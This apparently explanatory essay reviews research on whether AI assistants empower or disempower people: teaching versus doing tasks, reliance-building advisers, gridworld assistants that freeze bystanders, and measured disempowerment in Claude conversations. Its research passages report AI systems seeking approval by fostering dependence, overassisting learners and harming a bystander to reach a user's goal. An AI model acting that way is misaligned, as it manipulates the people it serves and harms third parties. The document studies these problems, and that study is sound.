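An assistant that assumed it would always be available would never account for this benefit. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance in each period that it will start acting at random, or even against people's power, which would give it a reason to reduce people's dependence on it. In the maths example, suppose instead that the assistant may stop working for good. With γ at 0.9, and assuming the lessons take place, the student gains more from being taught than from having problems solved if the risk is above about 4%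 per period. If the assistant assumed a much smaller risk, it would keep solving problems instead of teaching.

The tests so far couldn't have revealed this trade-off, because the imitation player in Overcooked does not learn from the assistant and so had no future skills for the assistant to improve.

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how language models teach. One model played a student working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A second model, the teacher, read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. The four teacher models tested interrupted in 90% of cases, on average after only 18% of the reasoning. One of them, GPT-5.2, interrupted on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone.

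The interruptions turned wrong answers into right ones in 25.5% of cases and right answers into wrong ones in 5.4%. But they did not reliably help the student with new problems that required the same skill. On brain teasers, 50 human participants interrupted less often and later than the models did, and gave more hints, while the models tended to give complete solutions.

This fits an assistant that raises what a learner can achieve today but not later. The evidence about later achievement is weak, though, because the student was a language model. It "learned" only in that the researchers included the earlier problem and the help it had received in its prompt. A person might learn more from a worked solution, or forget it by the next day.

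### Dependence and paternalism

Doing tasks for people can make them rely on the assistant more over time. Oberman models an adviser whose messages increase how often a person follows its advice. If the adviser is rewarded for the person's approval and gives enough weight to future rewards, its best policy can be to build up reliance rather than give the most helpful answer. The model leaves out the loss of skills through disuse. Oberman notes that this would be a further harm, and that neither of the paper's two safeguards, a cap on influence and regular resets, would limit it.

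Not every loss of skill matters, however. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) would not call someone disempowered for losing the ability to navigate by the stars if they have GPS. Similarly, the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* says that having AI write all of their code doesn't by itself show that programmers have lost power in an important sense. It adds that formal measures of empowerment may be useful for tracking people's power even if they aren't suitable goals for an AI.

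The opposite danger is an assistant that teaches people things they don't want to learn. Someone who needs a tax return by tomorrow may have no interest in tax law. An assistant that maximized the control a person could have after learning might still insist on a lesson, because the measure counts the ability to fill in a form even if the person never wants to do it again. Letting people choose between help and instruction would take account of their wishes, which empowerment leaves out. But people can still choose what is convenient today and later regret becoming dependent on the assistant.

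### When helping one person harms another

An assistant that increases one person's control can reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids with boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, either by increasing the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps with its value under an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than the random one did.

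| What the assistant could do | Seeking the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any reduction, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%. Most of these figures are not far from that, but the 96% is a clear sign of systematic harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to reach, and so froze the bystander. The assistant that sought the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random.

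Under the theorem, a bystander ends up with less control if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the random assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. This is little more than adding up gains and losses, but it makes clear that the harm depends on what the assistant does as well as on the layout. In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it didn't move a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because moving it wouldn't have helped the user.

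To fix this, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant that sought only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Heitzig and Potham's formula protects the least powerful more than a simple sum does. At one setting, no gain to seven other people who each have one bit of choice could make up for taking away one person's last bit.

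The user and bystander in these grids followed fixed rules, so they couldn't learn to work around the assistant, and the assistant couldn't harm them by taking away chances to practise. Someone who counts control after learning would want to include both effects. In a shared classroom, for example, a tutor that gave one student all the practice time might reduce the control another student could learn without changing the control that student has now.

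### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered when they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A conversation shows "potential" disempowerment if it could lead to one of these, and "actualised" disempowerment if it contains signs that one has happened, such as regret over a message the AI had written.

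These differ from potential and effective empowerment, despite the similar words, because Sharma and colleagues explicitly measure what happens to people and not their capacities. Someone who regrets sending an AI-drafted message may be as able as before to write their own.

A language model classified the conversations. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of all conversations, and that actions had been distorted in 0.018%. They found no such signs for value judgements.

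The actualised figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to mention it. The classifier is also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Even so, 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000 a day.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. This supports Oberman's concern about advisers that seek approval, although the rated conversations may not be typical. It also means that a designer can't tell from users' ratings alone whether an assistant is helping people in the long run.

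None of these studies measures whether people can do less for themselves after months of using an assistant. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that completes tasks or to one that teaches, then test everyone with and without help at the start and again several months later. The tests would have to cover skills that the participants want to keep, since losing other skills may not matter to them.
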